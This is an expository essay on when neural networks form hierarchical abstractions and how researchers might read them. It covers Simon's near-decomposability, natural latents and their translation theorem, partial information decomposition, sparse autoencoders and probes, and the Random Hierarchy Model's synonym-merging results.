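# When learning systems form hierarchical abstractions, and how people could read them

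## What hierarchical abstractions are and how they are looked for

An abstraction is a summary that keeps what matters about many detailed states and drops the rest. Temperature, for example, summarises the motions of an enormous number of molecules, and for most purposes the individual motions can be ignored. A hierarchical abstraction is a set of such summaries in which the higher ones summarise, contain or generalise the lower ones, as "animal" generalises "bird" and "bird" generalises "robin". Artificial neural networks, the programs behind current image recognition and chatbots, often seem to form similar hierarchies during training, although nobody programs the levels into them. Researchers disagree about why and how often this happens, and about whether the levels they report exist in the network or are produced by the method used to look for them.

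The LessWrong post *public static what is abstraction* makes the basic idea precise. Let X be a detailed state, f(X) a summary of it, and Y anything "far away" from X, in the sense that many noisy variables lie in between. The summary is a good abstraction if

P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)),

so that someone who knows the summary predicts Y as well as someone who knows every detail. When a person types 4+3 into a computer, X is the pattern of voltages on the chip, f(X) is the number 7, and Y is what appears on the screen. An engineer repairing the chip cares about the voltages, though, and for that engineer 7 is a poor summary. *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction* (2021) likewise ties an abstraction to the questions somebody has chosen to ask: a physicist can replace the trillions of atoms in a ramp with a single angle because the physicist's questions barely depend on the atoms. Whether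 the world itself favours some summaries over others is a further matter, and the idea of a natural latent (a summary that makes the parts of a system independent and that an observer can recover from separate parts) is one attempt to say that it does.

### Three kinds of hierarchy

People use "hierarchy" for at least three different relations.

One type of hierarchy orders categories from specific to general. A robin is a bird, and a bird is an animal. Each more general category requires fewer properties and includes more cases. Whatever is true of all birds is also true of robins.

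Another relation holds between parts and wholes. Letters make up words and words make up phrases, but a letter is not a kind of word, and a word can have a meaning even if its letters do not. Lynch and Mallmann-Trenn (2019), in *Learning Hierarchically-Structured Concepts*, define this relation strictly. Each concept above the lowest level has exactly k parts one level down, and no two concepts share a part. A network should recognise a concept when a large enough fraction of its parts is present, so it should recognise the figure in Picasso's *Girl with a Mandolin* as human even though she lacks a mouth and legs. The ban on sharing parts is a heavy simplification, as they acknowledge, since real words often share letters.

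The last relation is temporal, with a goal divided into subgoals and subgoals into actions. *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* gives the example of a driver going from San Francisco to Los Angeles, who can plan the streets at each end separately because the Los Angeles route depends on the San Francisco route only through the choice of highway and a rough arrival time. Abel's dissertation on systems that learn from reward, *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), treats grouping situations and grouping actions into longer behaviours as separate problems, with separate algorithms.

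Evidence that a network represents one of these relations is not evidence that it represents another. A network may clearly represent "bird" as a kind of "animal" without doing anything like assembling words from letters. Papers fairly often blur this distinction. *Toward a Universal Cortical Algorithm* (2014), for example, describes deep learning as exploiting causes organised "compositionally or categorically", which groups the relation between parts and wholes with the relation between kinds.

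### Three places where it may lie

A hierarchy can be in the data, in the computation that builds later features from earlier ones, or in the arrangement of stored concepts. Each can exist without the others. The sixteen strings of four binary digits, from 0000 to 1111, each labeled "yes" or "no", are enough to show this.

Suppose the label is "yes" exactly when the first two digits match each other and the last two match each other. The data now have levels: digits, then pairs, then the whole string. A plain table of sixteen entries in random order still gives the right label every time, in one step, but the table has no hierarchy because nothing in it corresponds to "matching pair".

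If coin tosses set the labels instead of the rule, a program can still turn the first two digits into one of four arbitrary symbols, do the same with the last two, and look up the two symbols in a four-by-four grid. The program builds its later features from its earlier ones, but the hierarchy is only in its computation, because no rule about pairs produced the labels.

The final example uses the coin-toss labels and the one-step table again, but with the table's entries written on a sheet of paper in two clumps, each made of two smaller clumps. Anyone who maps the entries' positions will find a tree. The tree is a real feature of the layout, but it reflects neither the labels nor any step in finding them.

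### Inside a network

A neural network turns a list of numbers into another list of numbers in several stages, called layers. The input numbers might represent the pixels of an image or a sequence of tokens, which are the words and word pieces that language models process. Each layer takes weighted sums of the numbers it receives and then applies a non-linear function, such as one that sets negative values to zero. The list of numbers that a layer computes for one input is called the layer's activation.

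A network can have many layers without having many levels of abstraction. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) point out in *Representation Learning* that a composition of linear operations is itself a linear operation, so a hundred layers without the non-linear function can compute only what a single layer could. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds an update to the activation it receives instead of replacing it, and nothing requires later updates to be more abstract than earlier ones.

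Training sets the weights. A loss function L scores how wrong the output is; for a language model, the loss is high when the model gave little probability to the token that actually came next. Calculus then supplies, for every weight w, the slope of the loss with respect to that weight, and gradient descent moves each weight a small step downhill:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w,

where η is the step size. The procedure repeats this over batch after batch of examples. The usual loss has no term for levels. If levels appear, they appear because they helped to lower the loss, or as a by-product of the architecture or the training procedure.

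### Tools for finding concepts

An activation in a large model consists of thousands of numbers, and one concept is usually spread over many of them. Much of the field therefore works with concept directions, which are directions in the space of activations along which the presence or strength of a concept varies. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) connects this focus to the linear representation hypothesis, roughly the conjecture that networks encode concepts as directions. A simple way to find a direction v for French is to average the activations on French texts and subtract the average on other texts.

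A probe is a small model that a researcher trains to predict a property from activations. The most common kind computes σ(w·h + c), where h is the activation, w and c are learned, and σ converts the result into a probability. A good score shows that the activation contains the information, but not whether the network uses it. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) stress this limitation in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, their survey of 138 studies.

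Steering changes the activation while the network runs, for instance from h to h + αv, where α sets the size of the change. If the output switches to French, the direction has some causal effect, but even this evidence can mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample from Makelov and co-workers in which the edited direction mixes two components. One tracks the concept but has no connection to the output, while the other affects the output but is normally inactive. The edit passes a signal from the first to the second, so the answer changes through a route that the network was not using before the edit.

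Probes and steering both need someone to name the concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a second, smaller network whose encoder turns an activation h into a list z, usually much longer than h but with nearly all entries at zero, and whose decoder rebuilds the activation as

ĥ = b + Dz.

Each column of D is a learned direction, called a feature, and b is a constant offset. For the word "robin" the few non-zero entries of z might (this is an invented case) belong to a feature for birds, one for the colour red and one for the start of a sentence. Training minimises the average of

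‖h − ĥ‖² + λΩ(z).

The first term penalizes inaccurate copies, and the second penalizes having many active entries in z. Ω is often the sum of the absolute values in z, and λ sets its weight. Some versions instead keep a fixed number of entries and set the rest to zero. Researchers then read the texts on which a feature is active and give it a label.

The formula favors accurate copies made from few pieces. It doesn't measure whether those pieces match the concepts the original network uses, or whether general concepts are related to specific ones. A "bird" feature can also be inactive when the bird information is present, because a more specific feature may represent it instead (feature absorption).

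SAE features are also not necessarily better for steering. In a test that the survey reports, researchers tried to control which language Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, replied in. A direction taken straight from the activations scored 84.5, and the same method applied to SAE features scored 42.3. The two used different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole difference. The case for using SAEs is stronger in exploration, when nobody knows yet what to look for.

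### Where the question came from

The idea that complicated things tend to be organized in levels is much older than these tools. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) defined a hierarchy as a system made of subsystems, each of which is itself a hierarchy, down to some lowest level. He also asked why hierarchies are so common in nature.

His answer begins with two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Tempus builds each watch in one go, and if the phone rings, the unfinished watch falls to pieces. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch. Suppose that an interruption comes with probability 0.01 at each added part. Hora has 111 assemblies to complete per watch where Tempus has one. But an interruption costs Hora about 5 parts' worth of work and Tempus about 100,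 and Hora finishes an assembly in nine attempts out of ten (0.99¹⁰), against about 44 in a million for Tempus (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). Multiplying the three ratios,

(1/111) × (100/5) × (0.99¹⁰/0.99¹⁰⁰⁰),

gives a little under 3,800, which Simon rounds to 4,000: Tempus needs about that many times as long per watch. Simon did not take the figure seriously as an estimate for biology. His conclusion was that among possible complex forms, hierarchies are the ones that have time to evolve, provided that stable intermediate forms exist.

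That proviso matters just as much for learning. Simon extended the argument to human problem solving with the example of a safe that has ten dials, each with 100 settings. Opening it blindly takes about fifty billion billion tries, but if each dial clicks at its correct setting, it takes about 500. The reduction comes entirely from the clicks, so the argument is a reason to expect levels only in a learner that gets signals of partial success.

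Simon also argued that hierarchies are usually nearly decomposable, meaning that parts interact strongly within a subsystem and weakly across subsystems. He pictured a well-insulated building whose rooms have fairly good walls and are divided into cubicles by thin partitions. After a few hours, each room has settled at one temperature, but the rooms still differ from each other. From then on, one thermometer per room is enough to predict later temperatures. After some days, the whole building is at one temperature. This example fits the earlier definition of abstraction, with the room's temperature as f(X) and the other rooms as Y.

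Simon acknowledged a weakness here. People may be able to understand the world because it is hierarchic, or it may look hierarchic because people cannot understand the parts that are not. He thought the first explanation was at least half the truth, but he did not settle the question.

### The deep-learning claim

Fifty years later, a similar idea became part of the case for deep networks. Bengio and colleagues gave two reasons for stacking layers. First, later features can re-use earlier ones, along a number of paths that can grow exponentially with depth. Second, because abstract concepts "can often be constructed in terms of less abstract ones", higher layers can hold more abstract features, which are less sensitive to small local changes in the input. *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) called the automated discovery of abstraction the central concept of deep learning. In the standard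 example, from vision, successive layers represent edges, then corners, then parts of objects.

In vision, experiments supported the claim. Those cited by Lynch and Mallmann-Trenn found colours and textures in the lower layers of image networks, and parts, objects and scenes in the higher ones. However, some of this came from the networks' design. Convolutional networks, the usual image models of the time, contain a pooling step that merges neighbouring responses, so their designers built in part of the invariance.

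Language models fit this picture less well. In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) reasoned that if layers built ever higher abstractions, the activations of simple inputs should stop changing early. They measured the angle by which each layer turns the activation. In Pythia-410m, a small open model, the activations of 99.6% of tokens turned by similar small amounts throughout the middle layers, and the few that stopped early were mostly those of the first tokens of documents. In deeper models, the turns were smaller. Liu and colleagues conclude that most layers do similar work and average out one another's errors. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that models do not seem to use noticeably more layers for harder problems.

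However, an angle shows how far an activation moves and reveals little about what the movement encodes. Studies that look at content find levels of a sort. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that middle layers turn information about particular tokens into compact representations of rules. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) reports that abstraction peaks in intermediate layers, before the last layers shift to predicting the next token. Deeper layers of language models are therefore not always more abstract, but the weaker claim that these models contain abstractions at more than one level still holds.

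### The open questions

Three questions remain open. The first is which properties of the data, the task, the architecture or the course of training cause levels to form, and whether fitting the data well is ever enough. The second is how to identify the levels. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) asks under what conditions a simple, readable algorithm is a faithful interpretation of a network's low-level workings, and warns against "just-so" stories with no connection to those workings. Simon's doubt applies here too, but experiments can address it because a researcher can intervene on every number in a network. The third question is how to describe the levels, whether in sentences, code or a list of named concepts, so that another person can check the description and find out if it is wrong.

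## The view that the hierarchy lies in the world and efficient learners find it

One explanation is that learning systems form levels because the world already has them. On this view, a system that learns to predict its surroundings with little computation will come to track things like temperatures and species, because once it knows these, details about some parts of a gas or a forest add little to its predictions about the other parts. In Simon's insulated building, for instance, a learner that tracked every molecule would need far more computation than one that tracked only the temperature of each room, and it would predict hardly any better.

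*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives the mathematics for a single summary. In *Research Agenda* (2025), a plan for building a model of the world that people could read, Thane Ruthenis argues that our universe is "well-abstracting", meaning that the low-level parts of a system are independent given its high-level state. On this view, the shortest complete description of the universe is a hierarchy of summaries, and a learner that compresses its data well enough should arrive at that hierarchy. Part of the evidence is that people already use a similar hierarchy when they understand a body through its organs and an economy through its firms, in steps small enough for a limited working memory.

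### Mediation and redundancy

A latent variable is a quantity that nobody observes directly but that explains patterns in what people do observe. Let X₁, …, Xₙ be observations, such as the detailed states of separate chunks of a gas, and let Λ be a latent variable. Wentworth and Lorell call Λ natural if it meets two conditions. The first is mediation:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × … × P(Xₙ | Λ).

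For someone who knows Λ, learning about one part gives no further help in predicting another. The unknown bias of a die mediates between its rolls in this way. The second condition is redundancy:

H(Λ | Xᵢ) = 0 for every i.

The conditional entropy H(Λ | Xᵢ) is the average uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains for someone who knows Xᵢ. If it is zero for every part Xᵢ, any single part is enough to work out Λ. For example, the colour of a bike is redundant over small patches of a photograph of the bike, since each patch shows it. Real cases usually meet these conditions only approximately, so the theory also allows a small error ε in each.

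The temperature of a gas at equilibrium roughly meets both conditions, since any chunk reveals it and distant chunks have almost nothing else in common. The conditions also prevent Λ from containing too much or too little information. If Λ included the position of one molecule in the first chunk as well as the temperature, it would still mediate between the chunks, but nobody could recover that position from the second chunk. If Λ included only whether the temperature was above or below 20 degrees, every chunk would reveal it, but the chunks would remain correlated because they share the exact temperature.

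### The translation theorem

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem concerns two imaginary learners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations X₁ and X₂ but may explain them with different latents, Λᴬ and Λᴮ. The only requirement is that each latent mediates between the observations. Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses, exactly when hers is natural.

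A short proof shows that naturalness is enough. Because Alice's latent is redundant, she can compute it from X₁ alone, as f₁(X₁), or from X₂ alone, as f₂(X₂), and the two results always agree. Bob's latent is a mediator, so X₁ and X₂ are independent once its value is fixed, and therefore f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. Two independent quantities that always agree must be constant, so Alice's latent has only one possible value for each value of Bob's.

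No weaker condition is enough, because Bob may use X₁ itself as his latent. X₁ mediates trivially, since someone who knows X₁ has nothing more to learn about it. If Alice's latent must be a function of whatever latent Bob uses, it must be a function of X₁ and, by the same reasoning, of X₂, which is the redundancy condition.

It follows that a natural latent is the smallest mediator and the largest redundant variable, and that two natural latents over the same observations determine each other. With approximate conditions, the result becomes

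H(Λᴬ | Λᴮ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red,

where ε_med is the information that X₁ and X₂ still share given Bob's latent, and ε_red is the most uncertainty about Alice's latent that either observation leaves. Wentworth and Lorell work this out for a coin of unknown bias that somebody flips 1,000 times, and then another 1,000 times. The two batches nearly always have the same majority, unless the bias is very close to one half. On average, one batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other's majority, so the coin's bias fixes the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

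### An example with thermometers

Suppose a room's temperature is a whole number of degrees from 16 to 23, with all eight values equally likely, so specifying it takes 3 bits. Each thermometer reading has an independent error with a standard deviation of one degree. The temperature mediates exactly between readings, but it is far from redundant over single readings, because one reading leaves about 1.7 bits of uncertainty about it. For two single readings, the bound is 2 × 1.7 = 3.4 bits, which is too loose to be informative because Bob would be missing only 3 bits if he knew nothing.

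Fifty readings can be treated as two batches of 25. Averaging a batch reduces the error to 1/√25 = 0.2 degrees, which leaves only about 0.043 bits of uncertainty about the temperature. Any latent that makes the two batches independent must therefore determine the temperature to within about 0.09 bits, even if the person using it thinks in terms of boiler pressure and valve settings. With 100 readings in each batch, the bound falls below a ten-thousandth of a bit.

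Wentworth and Lorell recommend the same grouping for rolls of a die, but this grouping shows how much the result depends on the choice of observations. The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob divide the world into the same X₁ and X₂, and a natural latent need not exist for a given division. An exact one exists only if some constraint f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) links the two observations and they are otherwise independent.

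The guarantee also requires the learners to agree in their predictions. daniel c, a commenter on the LessWrong forum, points out that this condition fails in an ordinary case. People want to say that water was the same concept before and after chemists found that it is H₂O, but the discovery changed what people predicted about it. The guarantee therefore covers two learners who predict the chosen observations equally well. When one learner knows much more than the other, the guarantee does not by itself apply, although the two may still agree about some narrower set of observations.

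### From translation to compression

The theorem compares latents that learners already have. Wentworth and Lorell give only an informal argument that learners will form natural latents in the first place. A system that predicts some observations from others through a narrow channel should tend to send the smallest mediator through it. A system that must not depend on any single input should tend to track what is redundant across its inputs. A natural latent is both the smallest mediator and the redundant information. The LessWrong post *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* turns this into a search that a computer could run, which maximizes the total information that Λ gives about the separate observations, ΣI(Xᵢ; Λ), while keeping H(Λ) small.

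Ruthenis's argument from compression is more general. For any two variables,

H(X, Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − I(X; Y),

where I(X; Y) is the information they share. Two separate descriptions repeat those shared bits, and a good compressor stores them once, in a variable of their own. If several such variables have something in common, the compressor can extract that too, and the result has levels.

A serious objection to the claim that the shortest description has levels is that simple laws of physics plus an initial state already generate the whole history, so describing temperatures or species would only add length. A commenter raised this on *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 4*, where Ruthenis asks why our universe should be well-abstracting. Ruthenis conceded the point for a universe that someone can specify exactly at one simple moment, because every other moment could then be chaotic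 without lengthening the description.

Ruthenis's eventual reply starts from the fact that small differences in the initial state grow over time, so a description needs more decimal places of that state to reproduce a longer history within a fixed error. Ruthenis suggests that the description may be shorter if it supplies those digits indirectly, by stating what the later high-level history looks like. Ruthenis calls this reasoning raw, and the commenter answered that, if it were right, the great simplicity of the fundamental laws would be surprising.

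The argument seems much sounder for limited learners than for ideal ones. A program that recomputes the universe from its beginning may be very short, but nobody can use it to forecast tomorrow's weather from today's readings. The commenter suggested that a complexity measure with a memory limit might favour descriptions with several levels, and Wentworth and Lorell's narrow channel is a similar limit.

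### Factoring out what variables share

A single natural latent is not yet a hierarchy. To get one, Ruthenis proposes to replace a set of low-level variables X with functions of them, Q, that lose nothing, so that H(Q) = H(X), while making the sum of the separate entropies, ΣH(q), as small as possible. The procedure has four steps:

1. List every subset of the variables.
2. For each subset, define a variable q that holds all the information present in every member.
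3. Remove from each q whatever a larger subset containing the same members also shares, and delete any q that is left empty.
4. Place the q of a larger subset above the q of any smaller subset inside it.

An example with three rooms shows how this works. Let A be whether the building's heating is on, which affects all three rooms. Let B be the setting, high or low, of a thermostat that rooms 1 and 2 share. Let U₁, U₂ and U₃ be whether the window in each room is open. All five variables are independent and equally likely to take either value, so each carries one bit of information. The record for room 1 contains A, B and U₁, room 2's contains A, B and U₂, and room 3's contains A and U₃.

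| Rooms | What every member shares | What remains after step 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | A | A |
| 1 and 2 | A, B | B |
| 1 and 3 | A | nothing |
| 2 and 3 | A | nothing |
| 1 | A, B, U₁ | U₁ |
| 2 | A, B, U₂ | U₂ |
| 3 | A, U₃ | U₃ |

Separate records take 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 bits, and the factored version takes 5, which is the entropy of the system. The heating is at the top of the hierarchy, the thermostat is below it, and the windows are at the bottom. For someone who already knows A, the thermostat setting B is a natural latent for rooms 1 and 2, because either room's record reveals B and the two records have nothing else in common.

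The pieces are not always concepts a person would recognize. In Ruthenis's example of a toy shop, A is "a product" and A together with B is "a toy", but B alone is only what you add to "product" to get "toy". A piece may make sense only in combination with those above it. The levels can also be uneven. Here, room 3 has one fewer level than its neighbours. So even if the hierarchy is in the world, we shouldn't expect a network to devote one layer to each level.

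Ruthenis found that the procedure closely matches an existing framework, partial information decomposition (PID), which Sevostianov (2024) traces to a paper by Williams and Beer. Researchers already apply such analyses to both brains and artificial networks, according to *Shannon invariants* (2025). PID divides the information that two sources X and Y give about a target Z into a redundant part R, which either source supplies, a unique part for each source, U_X and U_Y, and a synergistic part S, which only the two together supply. *From Babel to Boole* (2023) describes general agreement on how the parts should add up:

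I(X, Y : Z) = R + U_X + U_Y + S,
I(X : Z) = R + U_X,
I(Y : Z) = R + U_Y.

With room 2 as the target and rooms 1 and 3 as sources, the left-hand sides are 2, 2 and 1 bits. If no part can be negative, the only solution is a redundant part R of 1 bit (the heating), a unique part of 1 bit for room 1 (the thermostat), and zero for the other parts.

In most cases, though, three equations do not determine four unknowns, so the answer also depends on how redundancy is defined. No definition is generally accepted for many variables. PID also gives only amounts of information, whereas Ruthenis needs variables that hold it. Examining every subset is also impractical, because the number of subsets doubles with each added variable. Three variables have 7 non-empty subsets, and a hundred have about 10³⁰. Ruthenis accepts that any working version would need shortcuts for deciding which subsets to examine.

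### Information that no single part carries

The rooms example was convenient because it contains no synergy. A system with synergy can be made from two independent random bits, X and Y, and their exclusive or (XOR), Z, which is 1 if X and Y differ and 0 if they match. Any two of the three variables are independent, so no two share information, and the factoring procedure returns all three unchanged. Listing all three takes three bits, but the system holds only two bits of information because any two of the variables determine the third. In PID terms, neither X nor Y alone provides any information about Z, so the one bit they provide together is entirely synergistic.

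This affects much more than puzzles about bits. Nobody can tell from a single atom that it belongs to a dog, or from a single instruction what a program does, because these properties depend on how the parts are arranged. A theory that handles only redundancy would suit gases much better than animals, and most of the abstractions that people care about depend on arrangement, as animals do.

The developers of natural latents acknowledged the problem in the discussion under an earlier post, also called *Natural Latents*. They agreed that requiring every part of an everyday object to reveal the latent is too strict. But the weaker condition they had considered, that the latent can still be determined after any one part is removed, is too lax, since a dog remains recognizable without many of its atoms. They would like a condition along the lines of "most random samples of 2% of the atoms are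 enough", but the obvious way to formalize it fails for constructions based on XOR.

Ruthenis's reply gives synergy a role in building the levels. For each subset of variables, the learner first looks for information about the whole subset that none of its smaller subsets reveals. It adds the results to the pool and then runs the factoring procedure on everything in it. The shape of a skull or a strand of DNA is largely synergistic over its own atoms, but "dog" is redundant across the skull, the DNA and the bark, if one is looking at an ordinary animal rather than a statue. The learner would therefore use synergy to get from atoms to features and redundancy to get from features to "dog". This account of how one level produces the next is attractive, but so far it rests on examples.

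With this reply, however, the procedure no longer gives the shortest description. For the two bits X and Y alone, the enlarged pool also contains their XOR, so the procedure needs three bits to describe a two-bit system. Ruthenis admits that this is unsolved, but tentatively suggests that synergistic information may describe what kind of system one is looking at rather than its current state. In that case, the total should include the information in the system's structure, and nothing is counted twice. A commenter proposed the simpler repair of storing X and Y with a rule that computes Z from them, which Ruthenis thought inelegant but workable. This reduces the description to two bits plus the length of the rule, but the learner must then search for rules as well as shared information, which is harder than the original task.

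### Objects that change their carriers

The factoring procedure also assumes a fixed list of variables that the learner can sample many times. *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 2* gives a counterexample from Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a fixed rule updates the cells according to their neighbours. A glider is a pattern of five "on" cells that reappears one cell further along a diagonal every four steps. After 400 steps it is 100 cells away and made up of entirely different cells. The glider is plainly a useful abstraction, but it doesn't summarize any fixed set of cells.

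Ruthenis finds the same problem almost everywhere. The text on a newspaper's front page is about different events each day, and the light-sensitive cells of an eye respond to a dog at one moment and a car at the next. Cameras and language models receive all their data through such inputs, so a theory of what learners find must address the problem.

The proposed solution is an ability that Ruthenis calls "truesight". A learner that already knows some abstractions can estimate which others are likely to be nearby, and it can try different transformations of the data until something familiar appears. Convolutional networks have a limited version built in, because they apply the same feature detector at every position in an image. A commenter doubted that an explicit search is always necessary, because in an otherwise empty grid, recording which cells changed over 1,000 steps would make the glider's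 trail stand out.

Ruthenis acknowledges a circularity in this theory in *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 3*. Learning an abstraction requires many samples of the same structure, but recognizing that structure in shifting data requires knowing the abstraction. Ruthenis wants a process that learns the abstraction and how to recognize the structure together, but does not yet have one. Image networks learn to recognize dogs in new positions, so the circularity does not prevent learning in practice, at least where designers have supplied the right symmetry. But their success does not show that they learn the way this theory describes.

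### Networks are not ideal compressors

Training partly rewards compression. A language model's loss is, apart from the choice of units, the number of bits needed to store the text using the model's predictions, so a lower loss means a shorter encoding. But the usual loss does not count the size of the model. A network can devote many weights to an arbitrary table, like the sixteen-entry table of binary strings described earlier, and the loss does not penalize it for lacking a more compact rule.

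The translation theorem does not exclude such a network either. Its proof allows Bob to use the raw observation X₁ as his latent. A system that has only memorized the first batch of thermometer readings therefore meets the theorem's requirement, because somebody could average the readings to get the temperature, even though the system itself has not computed the average. The theorem guarantees that one latent is a function of another, but it does not limit how complicated that function is. Wentworth and Lorell describe the result as translatability "in principle" and leave the two agents to match words to latents.

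Defenders of the view can answer that real learners, unlike a memorizer, have limited capacity and must cope with inputs they have not seen before. A theorem in *General agents need world models* supports part of this answer. Richens, Everitt and Abel prove that any agent able to generalize across goals that take several steps must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that better performance or more complex goals require a more accurate model. This rules out highly capable general agents with no world model, but an accurate model could still be unstructured. Wentworth and Lorell also point to more direct evidence, namely signs that separately trained networks develop similar representations.

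Ruthenis thinks networks may well contain a neat hierarchy, but nobody knows how to decode it. *Research Agenda* therefore proposes a separate compressor that writes its results in a language people can read.

Limited capacity is also a problem for the idea that the world alone determines which abstractions a learner forms. One commenter on *Research Agenda* noted that there is no end to what one could discover about wrinkled shirts, including whether a sheep's diet affects the wrinkles in its wool, and argued that only a system that wants something has a reason to learn some facts and ignore the rest. Ruthenis replied that designers can choose training data to suit the subject they want to understand, and that a good world-model stores ingredients from which it can assemble a specific concept when someone needs it. If Ruthenis is right, the structure of the world limits which abstractions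 are worth having, and the choice of data determines which of them a particular learner acquires.

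## The view that hierarchy is learned when data reveal it level by level

Data can have a hierarchy that training never finds. Suppose a string of random bits is labeled 1 if it contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. This function, called parity, can be computed hierarchically by finding the parity of each pair of bits, then of each pair of results, and so on up to the label. But knowing all but one of the bits gives no information about the label, so a learner that has found part of the answer gets no signal that it has made progress.

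Several groups of theorists therefore argue that a system can learn a hierarchy in data only if each level leaves a statistical trace that training can detect before the system knows the next level. Similarly, someone can crack Simon's ten-dial safe quickly only if each dial clicks at its correct setting.

### The Random Hierarchy Model

Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, turned this idea into something measurable. Their Random Hierarchy Model (RHM) is an artificial source of labelled strings with five settings:

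- v, the number of symbols in the vocabulary at each level
- m, the number of rules for rewriting each symbol
- s, the number of symbols that each rule produces
- L, the number of levels
- n_c, the number of classes

Before any data exist, the experimenter draws all the rules at random and then keeps them fixed. Each string comes about as follows:

1. Pick a class label.
2. Pick one of the label's m rules at random and replace the label with the s symbols that the rule gives.
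3. Replace each of those symbols in the same way, using the rules for the next level down.
4. Stop after L rounds. The learner gets the final string and the label, but none of the symbols in between.

Groups of symbols that stand for the same hidden symbol are synonyms. No group stands for more than one hidden symbol, so anyone who knew the rules could work backwards from the string to the label. Real words are often ambiguous, so this is a simplification, like the ban on shared parts in Lynch and Mallmann-Trenn's definition.

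With v = 8, m = 4, s = 2, L = 3 and 8 classes, the label becomes two symbols, then four, then eight. This involves 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 choices with four options each, which gives 4⁷ = 16,384 strings per class and 131,072 in all. These are a small part of the 16.8 million possible strings of eight symbols from a vocabulary of eight.

### Finding synonyms by counting

At the lowest level of this example, eight hidden symbols have four pairs each, so 32 different pairs can occur. Suppose that the pairs "ab" and "ce" both stand for the hidden symbol G. Whether G turns into "ab" or "ce" is a random choice that has nothing to do with the label. So for every class α,

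P(α | first pair is ab) = P(α | first pair is ce).

Pairs that stand for another hidden symbol usually have different probabilities, because random rules make G more common in some classes than in others. A learner can therefore find synonyms without seeing any hidden symbols, by counting how often each pair occurs in each class and grouping the pairs whose counts match.

This takes enough data for the differences between groups of synonyms to stand out from the sampling noise. Within one class, three successive choices among four rules determine the first pair, so 4³ = 64 equally likely routes lead to 32 pairs, an average of two routes per pair. If the routes behave like independent draws, the number per pair typically varies by about √2 around this average. The signal is this variation relative to the average, which is √2/2, or about 0.71.

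The noise comes from the limited training set. Among P training strings, a given pair occurs at the start of a string from a given class about P/(8 × 32) = P/256 times, with a relative error of about 1/√(P/256). At P = 512 the average count is 2 and the error is 0.71, the same size as the signal. In general, the two are equal when

P = n_c · m^L,

and the vocabulary size cancels out. For the example this gives 8 × 4³ = 512 strings, or 0.4% of the total. The derivation drops constants and assumes that m is large, so 512 is an order of magnitude and a real network might need several times as many.

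### How a network merges them

Counting is something that a person might do, and it is not obvious that gradient descent does anything similar. Cagnetta and colleagues worked this out for a two-layer network that sees only the first group of each string. Every possible group μ has its own input, and all the weights of the hidden layer start out equal. After one training step, the response of hidden unit h to the group μ has changed, apart from the step size, by

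Σ_α a_hα · [N(μ; α)/P − N(μ)/(n_c P)].

Here N(μ; α) is the number of training strings in class α that begin with μ, N(μ) is the number in all classes, and a_hα is a fixed random weight that links the unit to the class. The expression depends on the group μ only through these counts. As the training set grows, the counts of synonyms become proportional to the same values, so the unit responds to "ab" and "ce" in the same way.

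In a deep network, the next layer can then treat all the pairs for G as one symbol. The string of eight symbols effectively becomes a string of four, and the same grouping can reduce it to two and then to a label.

Cagnetta and colleagues tested the prediction on convolutional networks with L + 1 layers. They counted a task as learned when the test error fell below a tenth of the error from guessing. The number of examples needed closely followed n_c · m^L over a range of values of v, m and L, and fully connected networks with more than L layers gave similar results. Because a string has d = s^L symbols, the factor m^L grows only polynomially with the string's length (as d² in the example).

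Two-layer networks learned only when trained on a sizeable fraction of all possible strings. The conjecture is that a shallow network needs on the order of m^(s^L) examples, whereas a deep one needs m^L. In the example, these come to 4⁸ = 65,536, which is half of all the strings, and 4³ = 64. The expressions leave out constants and the factor for the number of classes, so they are useful mainly for showing how the requirements grow. Adding one level multiplies the deep requirement by 4 but squares the shallow one, to about 4.3 billion. The experiments on shallow networks covered only strings of four symbols (L = s = 2), so the conjecture is mostly extrapolation.

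Depth alone is not enough either. Researchers can scale a network so that its features hardly change during training, which is called the lazy regime. Deep networks in this regime needed exponentially many examples, even when their layers matched the levels of the data exactly.

### The synonym-swap test

Good accuracy does not show that a network has merged synonyms. To check this directly, Cagnetta and colleagues replaced groups in a string with their synonyms and measured how much the activations changed. For layer k and synonyms at level l of the data, counting from the bottom, they computed

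S(k, l) = average ‖f_k(x) − f_k(x′)‖² / average ‖f_k(x) − f_k(y)‖²,

where f_k(x) is the activation of layer k for the string x, x′ is the same string after the swap, and y is an unrelated string. A value near 1 means that swapping synonyms disturbs the layer as much as replacing the whole string. A value near 0 means that the layer has become invariant, so it no longer distinguishes the synonyms. Swaps at higher levels exchange groups of hidden symbols, which changes longer stretches of the string.

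In a four-layer network trained on three-level data with v = m = n_c = 8, invariance to synonym swaps at level l appeared from layer l + 1 onwards. For example, swapping input pairs did not change the second layer's output, and the third layer's output was also invariant to swaps one level up. The first layer could not be invariant because a single linear transformation generally cannot give synonyms the same value. Invariance also appeared at the training-set size at which the test error fell. These results are good evidence that the levels are in the network's computation and not only in the data, at least for a convolutional network whose layers already group neighbouring symbols.

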